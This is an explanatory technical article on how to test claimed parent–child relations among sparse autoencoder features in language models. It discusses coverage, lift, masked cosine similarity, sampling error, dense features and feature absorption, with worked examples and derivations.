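# Testing claimed parent–child relations among sparse autoencoder features

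## Sparse autoencoder features and the claim that one is another's parent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name, called features. One feature might be active on the names of cities, and another only on mentions of Paris. Many researchers would describe the "city" feature as the parent of the "Paris" feature. Such relations are appealing because an SAE can have tens of thousands of features or even a million, which is too many to navigate as a flat list. But researchers use "parent" for several different claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

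### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer produces one list of numbers per token, called the activation vector, and later layers compute on it. A single entry in this vector rarely means anything on its own. Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, and that the model fits in more concepts than the vector has entries by letting the directions overlap a little. They use SAEs to look for these directions without knowing in advance what they represent.

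It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write them as follows:

```
f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂    = W_dec f(x) + b_dec
```

Here x is the activation vector, f(x) is a list with one activation per feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction, the SAE's approximate copy of x. Each row of W_enc is the encoder direction of one feature. To compute a feature's activation, the encoder takes the dot product of that row with x, adds a constant from b_enc, and applies the function σ, which sets any result that is too low to zero. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' decoder directions, each scaled by its feature's activation, plus the constant vector b_dec. The number of features is the dictionary width.

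Training adjusts all these numbers to make one quantity small:

```
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)
```

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The other term adds a fixed penalty λ for every active feature, which makes the autoencoder sparse. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations on each token. L0 is the average number of active features per token. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs from the Qwen team, the SAE for each layer of Qwen3-8B has 65,536 features, 16 times the number of entries in the model's activation vectors (4,096). On each token, 50 or 100 of these features are active. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs have from about 16,000 to a million features, with L0 between 10 and 150.

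Suppose the activation vector has two entries and the dictionary has three features: "city" with direction (1, 0), "Paris" with (0, 1) and "water" with (−0.6, −0.8). Encoder and decoder directions are the same, there are no constants, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Let the model's vector on the token "Paris" be (3, 2). The encoder computes 3, 2 and −3.4, σ replaces −3.4 with zero, and the decoder returns 3·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1) = (3, 2), an exact copy. On "Tokyo", with vector (3, 0), only "city" is active. On "river", with vector (−3, −4), only "water" is active, at 5. L0 averaged over the three tokens is 4/3. The "city" feature is also active on the one token where "Paris" is active. People have this pattern in mind when they call "city" the parent, but neither the equations nor the loss requires it.

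The names of features are also guesses. A person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a label, such as "city". McDougall and colleagues call the learned units "latents" to distinguish them from the conceptual features that a model supposedly uses. Whichever word one prefers, it is sensible to distinguish a feature, which is a unit of the SAE, from the concept that somebody takes it to stand for.

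One can check such a guess by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the same activation vectors with known labels. For "city", one collects tokens, marks the ones that name a city, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive on the city tokens and negative on the rest. The vector w then serves as a reference direction for the concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained one such probe on Gemma-2-2B for each possible first letter of a word and compared SAE features with the probes. Probes can only check concepts that somebody thought to label. SAEs are attractive mainly because they don't need labels, but for the same reason their features come without names.

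### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls "city" the parent of "Paris" may mean that the concept of Paris falls under the concept of a city because Paris is a city. That is a fact about the world and doesn't depend on any model. Researchers who need many such facts often take them from WordNet, a hand-built database of English whose "is-a" links run from owl to bird to animal. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) uses WordNet as its working definition of a semantic hierarchy.

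The claim may instead be that the model represents the concepts as nested, so that an activation vector that encodes Paris also encodes city. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) base an SAE design on this assumption in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. They argue that a vector that encodes "corgi" must also encode "dog". Following earlier work by Kiho Park and colleagues, they treat the vector for "corgi" as the sum of the vector for "dog" and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. In the toy case above, (3, 2) is likewise the sum of (3, 0) for city and (0, 2) for what is particular to Paris.

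The claim may instead be only about the SAE, that whenever the "Paris" feature is active, the "city" feature is too. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, list this among their requirements for a sound hierarchy. Other work applies the same implication from child to parent to different objects. Chanin and colleagues state it for the true directions underlying the model's activations, not for the SAE's units. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a generator of artificial test data, applies it to the ground truth by setting a child to zero wherever its parent is zero. Because the formula looks the same each time, these claims are easy to confuse.

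Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested whether a language model encodes nesting between concepts by learning linear maps from the activation vector of a child concept to that of its parent. They trained the maps on some branches of a hierarchy and tested them on others. For places, for example, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. On Llama 3.1 8B, the maps picked the right parent for 52 percent of research topics and 93 percent of organisations, with places, people and organisms in between. They also edited the model's activations, for instance by replacing the "part of France" direction in "Paris" with "part of Germany", and checked whether its prediction changed to match. These edits succeeded in 35 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the domain. The model therefore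 seems to encode much of this nesting and to use some of it.

The maps correctly placed "dolphin" under cetaceans, but then placed it under fish. They placed Leping, a city in China, under India, and one level up under Eastern Asia, although India is not in Eastern Asia. In both cases, the hierarchy read from the model differs from the real one. Sakata and colleagues had kept only relations that the model got right in a multiple-choice quiz, so the error may lie in the linear map rather than in the model.

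Nava and Wyart show that a nested arrangement of word vectors can result from word co-occurrence alone, meaning which words appear near each other in text. In word2vec, a much simpler method that learns vectors from co-occurrence, the main axes of variation separate plants from animals and then birds from fish. The vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score its output words behave similarly. Finding vectors arranged like a taxonomy therefore leaves open whether any computation in the model depends on that taxonomy.

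The features can also fail to show nesting that the model has. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that is active on most tokens beginning with S but inactive on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and the probe finds "starts with S" in its activation vector. A separate feature for the word "short" is active instead, and its decoder direction includes part of the S direction. This is called feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty λ encourages it because one active feature is penalized less than two. Sometimes there is no parent feature to test at all. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes how feature splitting can replace a general feature for punctuation marks with separate ones for commas, periods and question marks. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026)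 predicts that such lost parents return once the dictionary is large enough, but notes that this seems in tension with the experiments on splitting and absorption. If the prediction is right, a missing parent is evidence about the dictionary width, not the model.

The reverse failure also occurs, with features that nest where the concepts do not. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and examined a feature for time words such as "today" and "morning". It is active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" is active, but only faintly, and the implication does not reflect a relation between the concepts. Grandien and colleagues report an odder case from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. One feature, "pool", has swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards among its children. No real-world category contains all three, but the English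 word "pool" covers most of them. Grandien and colleagues trace the grouping to CLIP's training on captions, so the nesting is present in the model as well as its features, though not in the things themselves.

### What a parent is not

Several other relations produce much the same activations as parenthood. Suppose the "Paris" feature is active on 1,000 tokens.

A duplicate would be a second "Paris" feature, active on the same 1,000. The two features are always active together, so a test that checks only whether the supposed parent is active whenever the child is will accept either one as the other's parent. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, guard against this by requiring the child to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents supply.

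A frequent companion is a feature for something that often appears in the same texts. If the texts are travel guides, "hotel" might be active on 700 of the 1,000 tokens where the Paris feature is active, even though Paris is not a kind of hotel. The extreme case is a dense feature, which is active on a large share of all tokens. Cao and colleagues found one that was active on 20 percent of their test tokens. They could not interpret it, but it was active wherever most of the interpretable features were.

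Grandparents are harder to exclude because they are real ancestors of the child feature. If "place" is above "city" and "city" is above "Paris", then strict nesting makes both "place" and "city" active on all 1,000 tokens where "Paris" is active, so the implication does not distinguish the parent from the grandparent. Grandien and colleagues delete a direct link wherever a longer path already connects the two features, but this works only if the SAE has the intermediate feature. In an SAE without a "city" feature, "place" becomes the parent of "Paris", so parenthood in this sense always depends on the particular dictionary.

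Researchers disagree on whether a part can be the child of a whole, as Paris is part of France. Sakata and colleagues treat "is-a" and "part-of" links alike. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) draws its children from relations such as "part of", so a tire is a child of a car. Grandien and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of hierarchy but accept "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis" because it is a specific aspect of the game. Counting only "is-a" links has a clear advantage for testing. Since Paris is a city, "city" should be active on every Paris token, whereas a text about tires may not mention a car, which leaves a test based on implication with no definite prediction to check. A feature's label may not show which kind of link applies, since a feature labeled "France" may stand for the country, of which Paris is a part, or for French places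 in general, of which Paris is one.

The last example also shows why a feature may need more than one parent. Paris is a city and a French place, and neither category includes the other. Cao and colleagues allow each feature only one parent, as do Muchane and colleagues, while Grandien and colleagues and Shen and colleagues allow several. In the graph that Shen and colleagues obtained from Gemma-2-2B, about 24 percent of the features with any parent had more than one. Even WordNet is not a tree, so Nava and Wyart had to pick one parent per word to make it into one. If a feature can have only one parent, good evidence for "French place" as the parent of "Paris" also counts against "city".

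### Where the claims come from

Many claimed pairs come from comparing dictionaries of different widths. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 30 to 10,000 features on a small language model trained on children's stories, and found that the larger SAEs split the smaller ones' broad concepts into special cases. The broad feature then looks like the parent of the narrow ones that replaced it. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) train a series of SAEs together with the links between them and treat splitting as a sign of hierarchy.

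Another method starts from a single trained SAE. Grandien and colleagues ran 500,000 images through each of their SAEs, computed how often one feature in a pair was active when the other was, and linked the pairs that passed a threshold. For an ordinary SAE on CLIP, roughly 3,000 links among 2,100 features remained after pruning.

Some architectures build the hierarchy in. In the design of Muchane and colleagues, a narrow feature can be active only if its assigned broad feature is. Finding this pattern in such an SAE is therefore no evidence that the broad feature is really the narrow one's parent, because the architecture guarantees it. They show appealing examples from Wikipedia text, such as "marriage" with "engagement" and "divorce" beneath it, although divorce is not a kind of marriage. When Grandien and colleagues trained the same design on image data, the children almost never scored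 as more specific than their parents on the measure used.

### What a test has to decide

An SAE can reconstruct its data well without showing which features are parents of which. Shen and colleagues built a toy model with 24 known features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. An ordinary SAE recovered all 24 and reconstructed the data essentially perfectly, but it did not identify any parent–child links. Tree SAE and the method of Luo and colleagues do produce links, but each found the correct parent for only two of the eight features with one parent, and the correct pair for none of the eight with two. The method that Shen and colleagues propose found every parent and rejected all 32 decoys, which included grandparents and features that merely occur alongside the child. This result is less surprising than it looks, because the toy data follow the rule the method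 assumes, that a child is active only when all its parents are. For a real language model, there is no reliable list of true parents to check the results against.

Anyone who tests whether "city" is the parent of "Paris" has to decide whether the claim is about the world, the model or the features, and then find a measurement that could show it to be false. For the features, activation of "Paris" should imply activation of "city" but not the reverse, and this implication should hold more often than it would for an unrelated feature that is active as frequently as "city". "Paris" should add something that "city" lacks, no other feature should come between them in the hierarchy, and the two should share a meaning as well as a set of tokens. If "city" is inactive on "Paris", the claimed relation may be false, or the SAE may have folded the city direction into its "Paris" feature, and activations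 alone will not always distinguish these cases.

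## Whether the child's activation implies the parent's

The most direct way to test whether "city" is the parent of "Paris" is to run a large amount of text through the model and count how often the two features are active together. Cao and colleagues require the parent to be active wherever the child is, which they call activation coverage. They note that earlier work identified parents and children by this requirement alone, and argue that it is necessary but not sufficient.

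### Coverage and its reverse

The count gives two ratios:

```
coverage         = P(parent active | child active) = n_both / n_child
reverse coverage = P(child active | parent active) = n_both / n_parent
```

Here n_child and n_parent are the numbers of tokens on which the child and parent features are active, and n_both is the number on which both are active. Cao and colleagues examine a definition in which a feature is active whenever its activation is above zero, and a pair passes if its coverage exceeds a chosen threshold.

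A parent needs high coverage and low reverse coverage. Every mention of Paris is a mention of a city, but most mentions of cities are about other cities. If both ratios are close to 1, the two features are probably duplicates. Both ratios depend on the choice of text. In a collection of guidebooks to Paris, nearly every city token is also a Paris token, so the city feature would look like a duplicate of the Paris feature even though it is the true parent.

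Reverse coverage equals coverage multiplied by n_child / n_parent, so once coverage is near 1, it only compares how frequent the two features are. Any feature that is active much more often than the child has low reverse coverage, regardless of what it represents. Reverse coverage is therefore useful for detecting duplicates, but it can't distinguish a real parent from a feature that is merely dense.

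### The subsumption rule

In 1999, Sanderson and Croft used this pair of conditions in *Deriving concept hierarchies from text* to arrange the words and phrases from a set of search results into a menu, with general terms above specific ones. In their definition, a term x subsumes a term y if P(x|y) = 1 and P(y|x) < 1, where P(x|y) is the share of documents containing y that also contain x. Many sensible pairs narrowly failed the first condition because a few documents mentioned y without x, so they relaxed it to P(x|y) ≥ 0.8, a threshold they chose by informally inspecting pairs.

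The relaxed rule can accept near-duplicate features as parent and child. Suppose two features are each active on 500 tokens and share 490 of them. Both conditional probabilities are 0.98, which is above 0.8 and below 1, so each feature subsumes the other. Sanderson and Croft made the more frequent term the parent, which sets the direction of the relation but does not exclude duplicates. Excluding them requires an upper limit on reverse coverage well below 1.

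Relaxing the rule also means that the relation no longer always carries over from parent to grandparent. Suppose "place" is active on 80 percent of the "city" tokens and "city" on 80 percent of the "Paris" tokens. If "Paris" tokens are rare enough, "place" could still be inactive on all of them, since it misses 20 percent of the "city" tokens. Sanderson and Croft do not require the relation to carry over. They cite an example from earlier work: Captain Ahab is a ship's captain, and a ship's captain is a profession, but it is less clear how Ahab relates to "profession".

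They tested the rule by asking eight users to judge pairs from 50 hierarchies, each built from the top 500 documents for one query. The users, who did not know that some pairs were random, found 67 percent of the subsumption pairs interesting, against 51 percent of the random ones. Among the interesting pairs, they classed the child as a type of its parent in 23 percent of subsumption pairs and 8 percent of random pairs. They classed it as an aspect of its parent in 49 and 47 percent, so subsumption made almost no difference for that relation. The random pairs still had the more frequent term as the parent, and all the terms came from documents on one subject. Frequency and a shared subject were evidently enough to make many pairs look hierarchical, which is a reason to compare any feature hierarchy with a random one before relying on its examples.

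### A count over a million tokens

Suppose the "Paris" feature is active on 500 of 1,000,000 tokens, and a dense feature that has nothing to do with Paris is active on 200,000, or 20 percent. If the two are independent, the dense feature is expected to be active on 100 of the 500 "Paris" tokens. That is a coverage of 0.2, and chance alone would rarely take it outside the range from 0.16 to 0.24. For an equally unrelated feature that is active on 1 percent of tokens, the expected coverage is 0.01. The same coverage can therefore mean different things depending on how often the proposed parent is active.

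Lift corrects for this by dividing coverage by the parent's base rate, which is the share of all tokens on which the parent is active:

```
lift = coverage / (n_parent / N) = N · n_both / (n_parent · n_child)
```

N is the total number of tokens. A lift of 1 is what independence predicts. Here are five invented candidates for the parent of "Paris":

| Candidate parent | Tokens active | Shared with "Paris" | Coverage | Reverse coverage | Lift |
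|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "city" | 10,000 | 480 | 0.96 | 0.048 | 96 |
| second "Paris" feature | 500 | 490 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1,960 |
| "hotel" | 2,000 | 350 | 0.70 | 0.175 | 350 |
| dense, unrelated | 200,000 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| dense, active on nouns | 200,000 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 5 |

Lift helps rule out unrelated dense features, which matters most when the coverage threshold is low. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) built "feature families" from SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts. They divided the number of abstracts on which two features were both active by the number on which one of them was active, and kept links above 0.1. An unrelated feature active on 20 percent of abstracts would easily pass that threshold by chance. But their average feature is active on less than 1 percent of abstracts,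 so 0.1 is far above chance for most pairs. They also kept only features whose labels predicted their activations well, kept only the strongest links among those features, and treated the more frequent feature in each link as the parent.

Lift is a poor way to rank parents, though. The duplicate and "hotel" both score higher than "city", because lift increases with rarity. Lift also stays the same when parent and child are swapped, so it can't show which feature is the parent. And it can never exceed 1 divided by the parent's base rate. A parent that is active on 20 percent of tokens cannot score above 5, even with perfect coverage. Requiring a lift of 10 would therefore reject every parent that is active on more than a tenth of all tokens, including any genuine ones. It makes more sense to require high coverage first and then use the base rate to choose among the parents that pass.

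Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, ran a similar test on 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. For each child feature, they chose as the parent the least frequent other feature that was active on at least 70 percent of the child's tokens. A language model then wrote a rule for each feature. A pair passed if, on held-out tokens, the child's tokens fit the parent's rule and the parent's other tokens did not fit the child's rule. The pass rate was 70 percent when the parent was active on less than 1 percent of tokens, but only 3 percent when the parent was active on more than 10 percent. One of the less frequent parents was a feature for news media, with Reuters and CNN beneath it. No pair passed when they replaced the parent with another feature of the same frequency. For 87 percent of the children, the only parent was active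 on more than 10 percent of tokens, so a hierarchy based only on how often the parent is active on the child's tokens would consist mostly of bad links.

High lift does not guarantee a shared meaning either. Zhang and colleagues also examined 120 pairs of features that were active together at least five times as often as expected by chance. For six of these pairs, no one could describe a pattern in the shared tokens, even where the features coincided 18 times as often as chance.

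### Small samples

Many features are rare, and a perfect record on a few tokens proves little. Suppose a child is active on 20 tokens and the proposed parent is active on all of them. If the true coverage were 0.9, this would still happen 12 percent of the time, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. At a true coverage of 0.86, it would happen about 5 percent of the time. So 20 out of 20 is good evidence that coverage is above 0.8, but it does not show that coverage is above 0.9, let alone that the child never occurs without the parent. Being 95 percent confident that coverage exceeds 0.95 requires 59 tokens without a miss, and the same confidence for 0.99 requires 299.

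That calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, which they rarely are. All 20 might come from one long article about Paris. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found dense features in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B that stay active over long stretches of consecutive tokens and switch when the subject changes (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*). If such a feature is active on 20 percent of the text in long runs, and the child's 20 activations all come from one passage, there is roughly a one in five chance that they all fall inside a run. The parent would then be active on all 20 tokens, but these would in effect be one observation. It is safer to count documents as well as tokens, and to check that the child's activations come from many documents.

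Searching for parents makes the problem worse. If tokens are independent, a feature that is active on 20 percent of them has a 0.2⁵ chance, or about 1 in 3,000, of covering every activation of an unrelated feature that is active only five times in the sample. The main SAEs of Cao and colleagues have 24,576 features. If all of them were that rare, the dense feature would fully cover about eight of them by chance.

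Lift is even less stable. If the parent is active on 1 percent of tokens and the child on only 20 tokens, one shared token gives a coverage of 0.05 and a lift of 5. Two unrelated features with these frequencies would share at least one token by chance 18 percent of the time.

Researchers usually deal with this by leaving out rare items. Sanderson and Croft removed very infrequent terms from their hierarchies, and Zhang and colleagues used only features that were active on at least 30 training tokens. Cao and colleagues required parents to be active at least once per 50,000 tokens, which allows parents with only 20 activations in a sample of a million tokens. A minimum count is a sensible precaution, but printing the counts next to the ratio is better because it lets readers tell 20 out of 20 from 500 out of 500.

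### Masked cosine similarity

Coverage ignores how strongly the features are active. Masked cosine similarity (MCS) takes this into account by comparing the two lists of activations:

```
MCS = Σ p·c / ( √Σp² · √Σc² )      summed over tokens where the child is active
```

Here p and c are the activations of the parent and child on a token. MCS is 1 when p and c are exactly proportional, and 0 when the parent is never active on tokens where the child is active.

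The measure comes from Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), who used it in *Towards Monosemanticity* to link features across SAEs of different widths. They computed the similarity once on the tokens where one feature is active and once on the tokens where the other is, then kept the larger value, so their version has no direction. They linked two features when this value exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the graph small enough to display while still showing some of the splitting. Features both split and merged from one SAE to the next, so the graph was more complicated than a tree.

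Bussmann and colleagues made the measure directional by using only the child's tokens, and raised the threshold to 0.6. They also multiplied the score by the child's largest activation divided by the parent's, hoping to give less weight to features that are barely active. But if the parent's largest activation is 20 and the child's is 10, even a perfect match scores 0.5 and misses the threshold. If the numbers are reversed, the score doubles and can exceed 1.

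Cao and colleagues compared four variants by including or omitting this scaling and using either the actual activations or binary ones, in which every non-zero activation becomes 1. They applied each variant to their own SAEs at several levels of sparsity and counted how many of the resulting pairs agreed with a linear probe for the child's concept. The unscaled binary variant did best at every level, and the scaled variant with actual activations did worst.

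The winner is coverage under another name. With binary activations, c is 1 on every token in the sum, so Σp·c and Σp² both equal n_both, and Σc² equals n_child:

```
binary MCS = n_both / √(n_both · n_child) = √(n_both / n_child) = √coverage
```

Ranking pairs by binary MCS gives the same order as ranking them by coverage, because taking a square root preserves order. But a threshold on binary MCS is looser than the same threshold on coverage. A binary MCS of 0.6 corresponds to a coverage of 0.36, and 0.4 to 0.16. The unrelated dense feature with an expected coverage of 0.2 would have a binary MCS of about 0.45.

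Discarding the strengths helps because a parent and child need not vary in proportion. Suppose the child's activations on four tokens are 5, 1, 1 and 1, and the parent's are 1, 5, 5 and 5. Coverage is perfect, but MCS is 0.43. A sentence mainly about the Louvre might activate "Paris" strongly and "city" weakly, which would not be evidence against a parent–child relation between them. MCS is also exactly 1 when the parent's activation is always a hundredth of the child's, the kind of case where strength would be most informative, because cosine similarity ignores overall scale.

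Cao and colleagues ran the comparison only on Tree SAEs, their own design, which assigns each feature a parent and silences the feature whenever that parent is inactive. The assigned pairs therefore always have a coverage of 1, which favours the variant that measures coverage. The four variants might rank differently on an ordinary SAE.

### Two failures in GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues illustrate the weakness of coverage with two features from Tree SAEs trained on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Feature 3098, their uninterpretable dense feature, is active on 20 percent of tokens and completely covers most of the interpretable features. Its decoder direction is close to the first principal component of the activation vectors, the direction along which they vary most. When they trained a probe for each of the ten features with the highest coverage, the direction of 3098 matched none of the probes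 well.

Lift would not have revealed this. If a parent with a base rate of 0.2 is active whenever the child is, the lift is 5, the highest value possible for that parent. The overlap is far too large to be chance, so the two features are related, but not as parent and child.

Sun and colleagues found that dense features tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, which may explain such overlaps. One feature in a pair is active towards one end of a line through the space of activation vectors, and its partner is active towards the other. The tokens of a narrow concept such as "Paris" have similar vectors, so they tend to fall at the same end. A dense feature's coverage of a child would then usually be close to 0 or 1, even though it averages 0.2 over all the children. If all the children were equally frequent, about a fifth of them would have nearly perfect coverage. The gate in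 a Tree SAE can also raise coverage, because any feature assigned to 3098 is active only when 3098 is.

Sun and colleagues also showed that dense features are not merely training errors. When they removed the directions of the dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE, almost no dense features appeared. Some of the dense features they could explain track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, and others are active mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. A feature of the second kind would cover "Paris", "Tokyo" and "bread" almost completely. It is arguably broader than each of them, but it is too general to be the parent someone would be looking for.

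Feature 1343, the "time" feature, is not dense. It has at least three children by the coverage measure. Features 7487 and 12625 are special cases of the "time" concept. A third child, 15275, is the feature for "Republican" and "Democrat", and the "time" feature is only faintly active on those tokens.

The gate could also explain this case. If training had assigned the party feature (15275) to the "time" feature (1343), the party feature could be active only where the "time" feature was, and even a faint activation of the "time" feature would be enough. But similar errors occur without a gate. Cao and colleagues examined two supposed children of one feature in a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries but does not assign parents. Both had a coverage of about 0.98, but one represented an unrelated concept.

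Coverage is still worth measuring. Cao and colleagues took 100 parents from ordinary SAEs and, for each, the 20 children with the highest coverage. At every level of sparsity, pairs with higher coverage agreed better with the child's probe on average. For one parent, they examined five children with coverage above 0.98, and all five were related to it in meaning. High coverage makes a pair a better candidate, but someone still has to check what the two features have in common, for instance with the reconstruction score that Cao and colleagues propose.

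### Weak activations and the threshold

The "time" feature passes because the definition counts any activation above zero. One remedy is to raise the cut-off. Suppose the feature usually reaches 6 on "today", between 3 and 5 on the tokens of its "Monday" child, and only 0.2 on party names. With the cut-off at zero, both children have a coverage of 1. With a cut-off of 0.6, a tenth of the usual strength, "Monday" still has a coverage of 1, but the party feature drops to 0. Computing coverage at several cut-offs is more informative than picking one. If raising the cut-off slightly reduces coverage from 1 to almost 0, the pair depends on faint activations.

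The cut-off should be relative to the parent's own typical or maximum activation, because features differ in scale. A strict cut-off would remove the false child of "time", but it would also remove some real children of other features, because feature absorption can weaken or silence a true parent on the tokens where its child is active. Shen and colleagues apply the coverage threshold to a whole set of parents at once, and also check how closely the parents' combined output matches the child's.

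Some SAEs apply their own cut-off before anyone measures coverage. A Top-K SAE keeps only the k largest activations, so a parent can be inactive simply because other features were stronger. Zhang and colleagues studied features for the first letters of words, on tokens where a child was active and its parent was not. With k = 20, the parent's value before the cut-off was positive on 85 to 96 percent of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12 percent for a random feature. The encoder had usually detected the parent's concept to some degree. With k at 80 or more, the parent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so a slightly larger k would rarely have made it active.

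Much larger changes in L0 do affect coverage. Zhang and colleagues compared Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 features each and found an average coverage of 0.41 at an L0 of 40, 0.91 at 160 and 0.99 at 640. Coverage was almost perfect at 640 partly because the parents had become much less selective. Only 16 percent of the tokens that activated a letter's main parent feature began with that letter, compared with 80 percent at an L0 of 40, and the feature was active on at least half the tokens for each of about nine different letters. At an L0 of 40, however, absorption often left the parent inactive when a child was active.

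## How feature absorption breaks the implication

A coverage test assumes that an SAE with a "city" feature and a "Paris" feature will activate both on the word "Paris", but training often produces SAEs that don't. Chanin and colleagues proved, using only a few dot products, that the sparsity penalty encourages this failure whenever two concepts are perfectly nested.

### The derivation

Let f1 be the direction of the concept "city", and f2 the direction of whatever is particular to Paris. Both have length 1 and are at right angles, so f1·f1 = f2·f2 = 1 and f1·f2 = 0. The model's activation vector is f1 on "Tokyo", f1 + f2 on "Paris" and, for simplicity, zero on tokens unrelated to cities. It is never f2 alone, because Paris is always a city.

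The SAE has one feature for each concept and no constants, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Its directions depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

```
            encoder direction    decoder direction
parent      f1 − δ·f2            f1
child       f2                   f2 + δ·f1
```

At δ = 0, each feature has exactly the direction of its concept. As δ grows, the parent's encoder direction subtracts more of Paris, and the child's decoder direction includes more of city. On "Tokyo" this makes no difference:

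```
parent activation = (f1 − δ·f2)·f1 = 1
child activation  = f2·f1 = 0
reconstruction    = f1
```

On "Paris" it does:

```
parent activation = (f1 − δ·f2)·(f1 + f2) = 1 − δ
child activation  = f2·(f1 + f2) = 1
reconstruction    = (1 − δ)·f1 + (f2 + δ·f1) = f1 + f2
```

On unrelated tokens both features are inactive. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ because the child adds exactly as much of f1 as the parent stops adding. This works only because the features are nested, so f2 never occurs without f1. If the activation vector were ever f2 alone, the child would add δ·f1 where there is no city, giving a squared error of δ².

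Since the reconstruction error is zero whatever δ is, only the sparsity penalty can favour one value over another. Chanin and colleagues penalize the sum of the activations instead of the number of active features, a common substitute that changes smoothly during training. If p11 is the share of tokens with both concepts and p10 the share with "city" alone, the average sum is

```
p11·(2 − δ) + p10
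```

Raising δ lowers this at a constant rate of p11, so the minimum is at δ = 1, where the parent is silent on "Paris". Suppose that 5 percent of tokens have both concepts and 20 percent have only "city":

| δ | Parent's activation on "Paris" | Average sum of activations | Average number of active features | Coverage, cut-off 0 | Coverage, cut-off 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
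| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty on the number of active features also favors full absorption (δ = 1), but it does not favor partial absorption. The result also holds when the child's decoder direction cannot grow longer. Many SAEs fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, so the child has to be active at √(1 + δ²) to make the same contribution. The sum of the activations on "Paris" still falls, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1.

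### Hard and soft absorption

The concepts are perfectly nested in every row of the table, yet coverage is 1, 1 and 0. As the child takes over more of the parent's direction, coverage stays at 1 until the parent's activation falls to the cut-off, then drops straight to 0. At δ = 0.5, any cut-off above 0.5 changes the result from pass to fail.

Absorption is hard when the parent is inactive on the child's tokens, as at δ = 1, and soft when the parent is active there but more weakly than usual. Chanin and colleagues call the soft kind partial absorption. In a coverage test, the boundary between the two depends on the cut-off, since a test with a cut-off of 0.6 counts a parent at 0.5 as inactive. MCS does not detect soft absorption in this example because MCS equals 1 for every δ below 1.

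Soft absorption also means that a stricter cut-off can remove real children along with false ones. At δ = 0.95, a true parent activates on its child's tokens at only a twentieth of its usual strength, and these activations can be identical to those of a false parent.

Hard absorption can even push coverage below chance. In the last row of the table, the parent is active on 20 percent of all tokens, so an unrelated feature would have an expected coverage of 0.2, while the true child has a coverage of 0. For rare features, however, below-chance coverage is only weak evidence of absorption. If "city" is active on 1 percent of tokens and "Paris" on 500 tokens, an unrelated pair with the same frequencies would share five tokens on average, but would share none about 0.7 percent of the time. Among thousands of candidate parents, that happens often. Many pairs also exclude each other for reasons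 other than absorption, as "Paris" and "Tokyo" do.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in a second sense, for the case where several children collapse into one shared direction for the whole family. Suppose k children are active at once, and each adds a detail of size α to what they share. Separate child features add kλ to the loss, where λ is the penalty per active feature. The shared direction alone adds λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, so it gives a lower loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). With two children and α = 0.5, the boundary is at λ = 0.5. With one child there is no such boundary, because a single child feature incurs no more penalty than the shared one and reconstructs better. On synthetic data, the switch to the shared direction came within 15 percent of the predicted value in all 30 settings tested. A coverage test can't be applied after this switch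 because the child features no longer exist.

### Four concepts in fifty dimensions

The derivation shows that absorption lowers the loss, but not that training produces it. To test whether it does, Chanin and colleagues built artificial 50-dimensional activation vectors from four orthogonal concept directions. The first concept was present in 25 percent of the vectors and the others in 5 percent each, always at strength 1. The team then trained an SAE with four features on 100 million of these vectors.

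When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. Chanin and colleagues then changed only the second concept, which still occurred in 5 percent of the vectors but now only where the first was present. The SAE now learned the δ = 1 solution. The parent feature kept the right decoder direction but became inactive whenever the child concept was present, and the child feature's decoder direction became a mixture of both concepts. The features for the two remaining concepts did not change.

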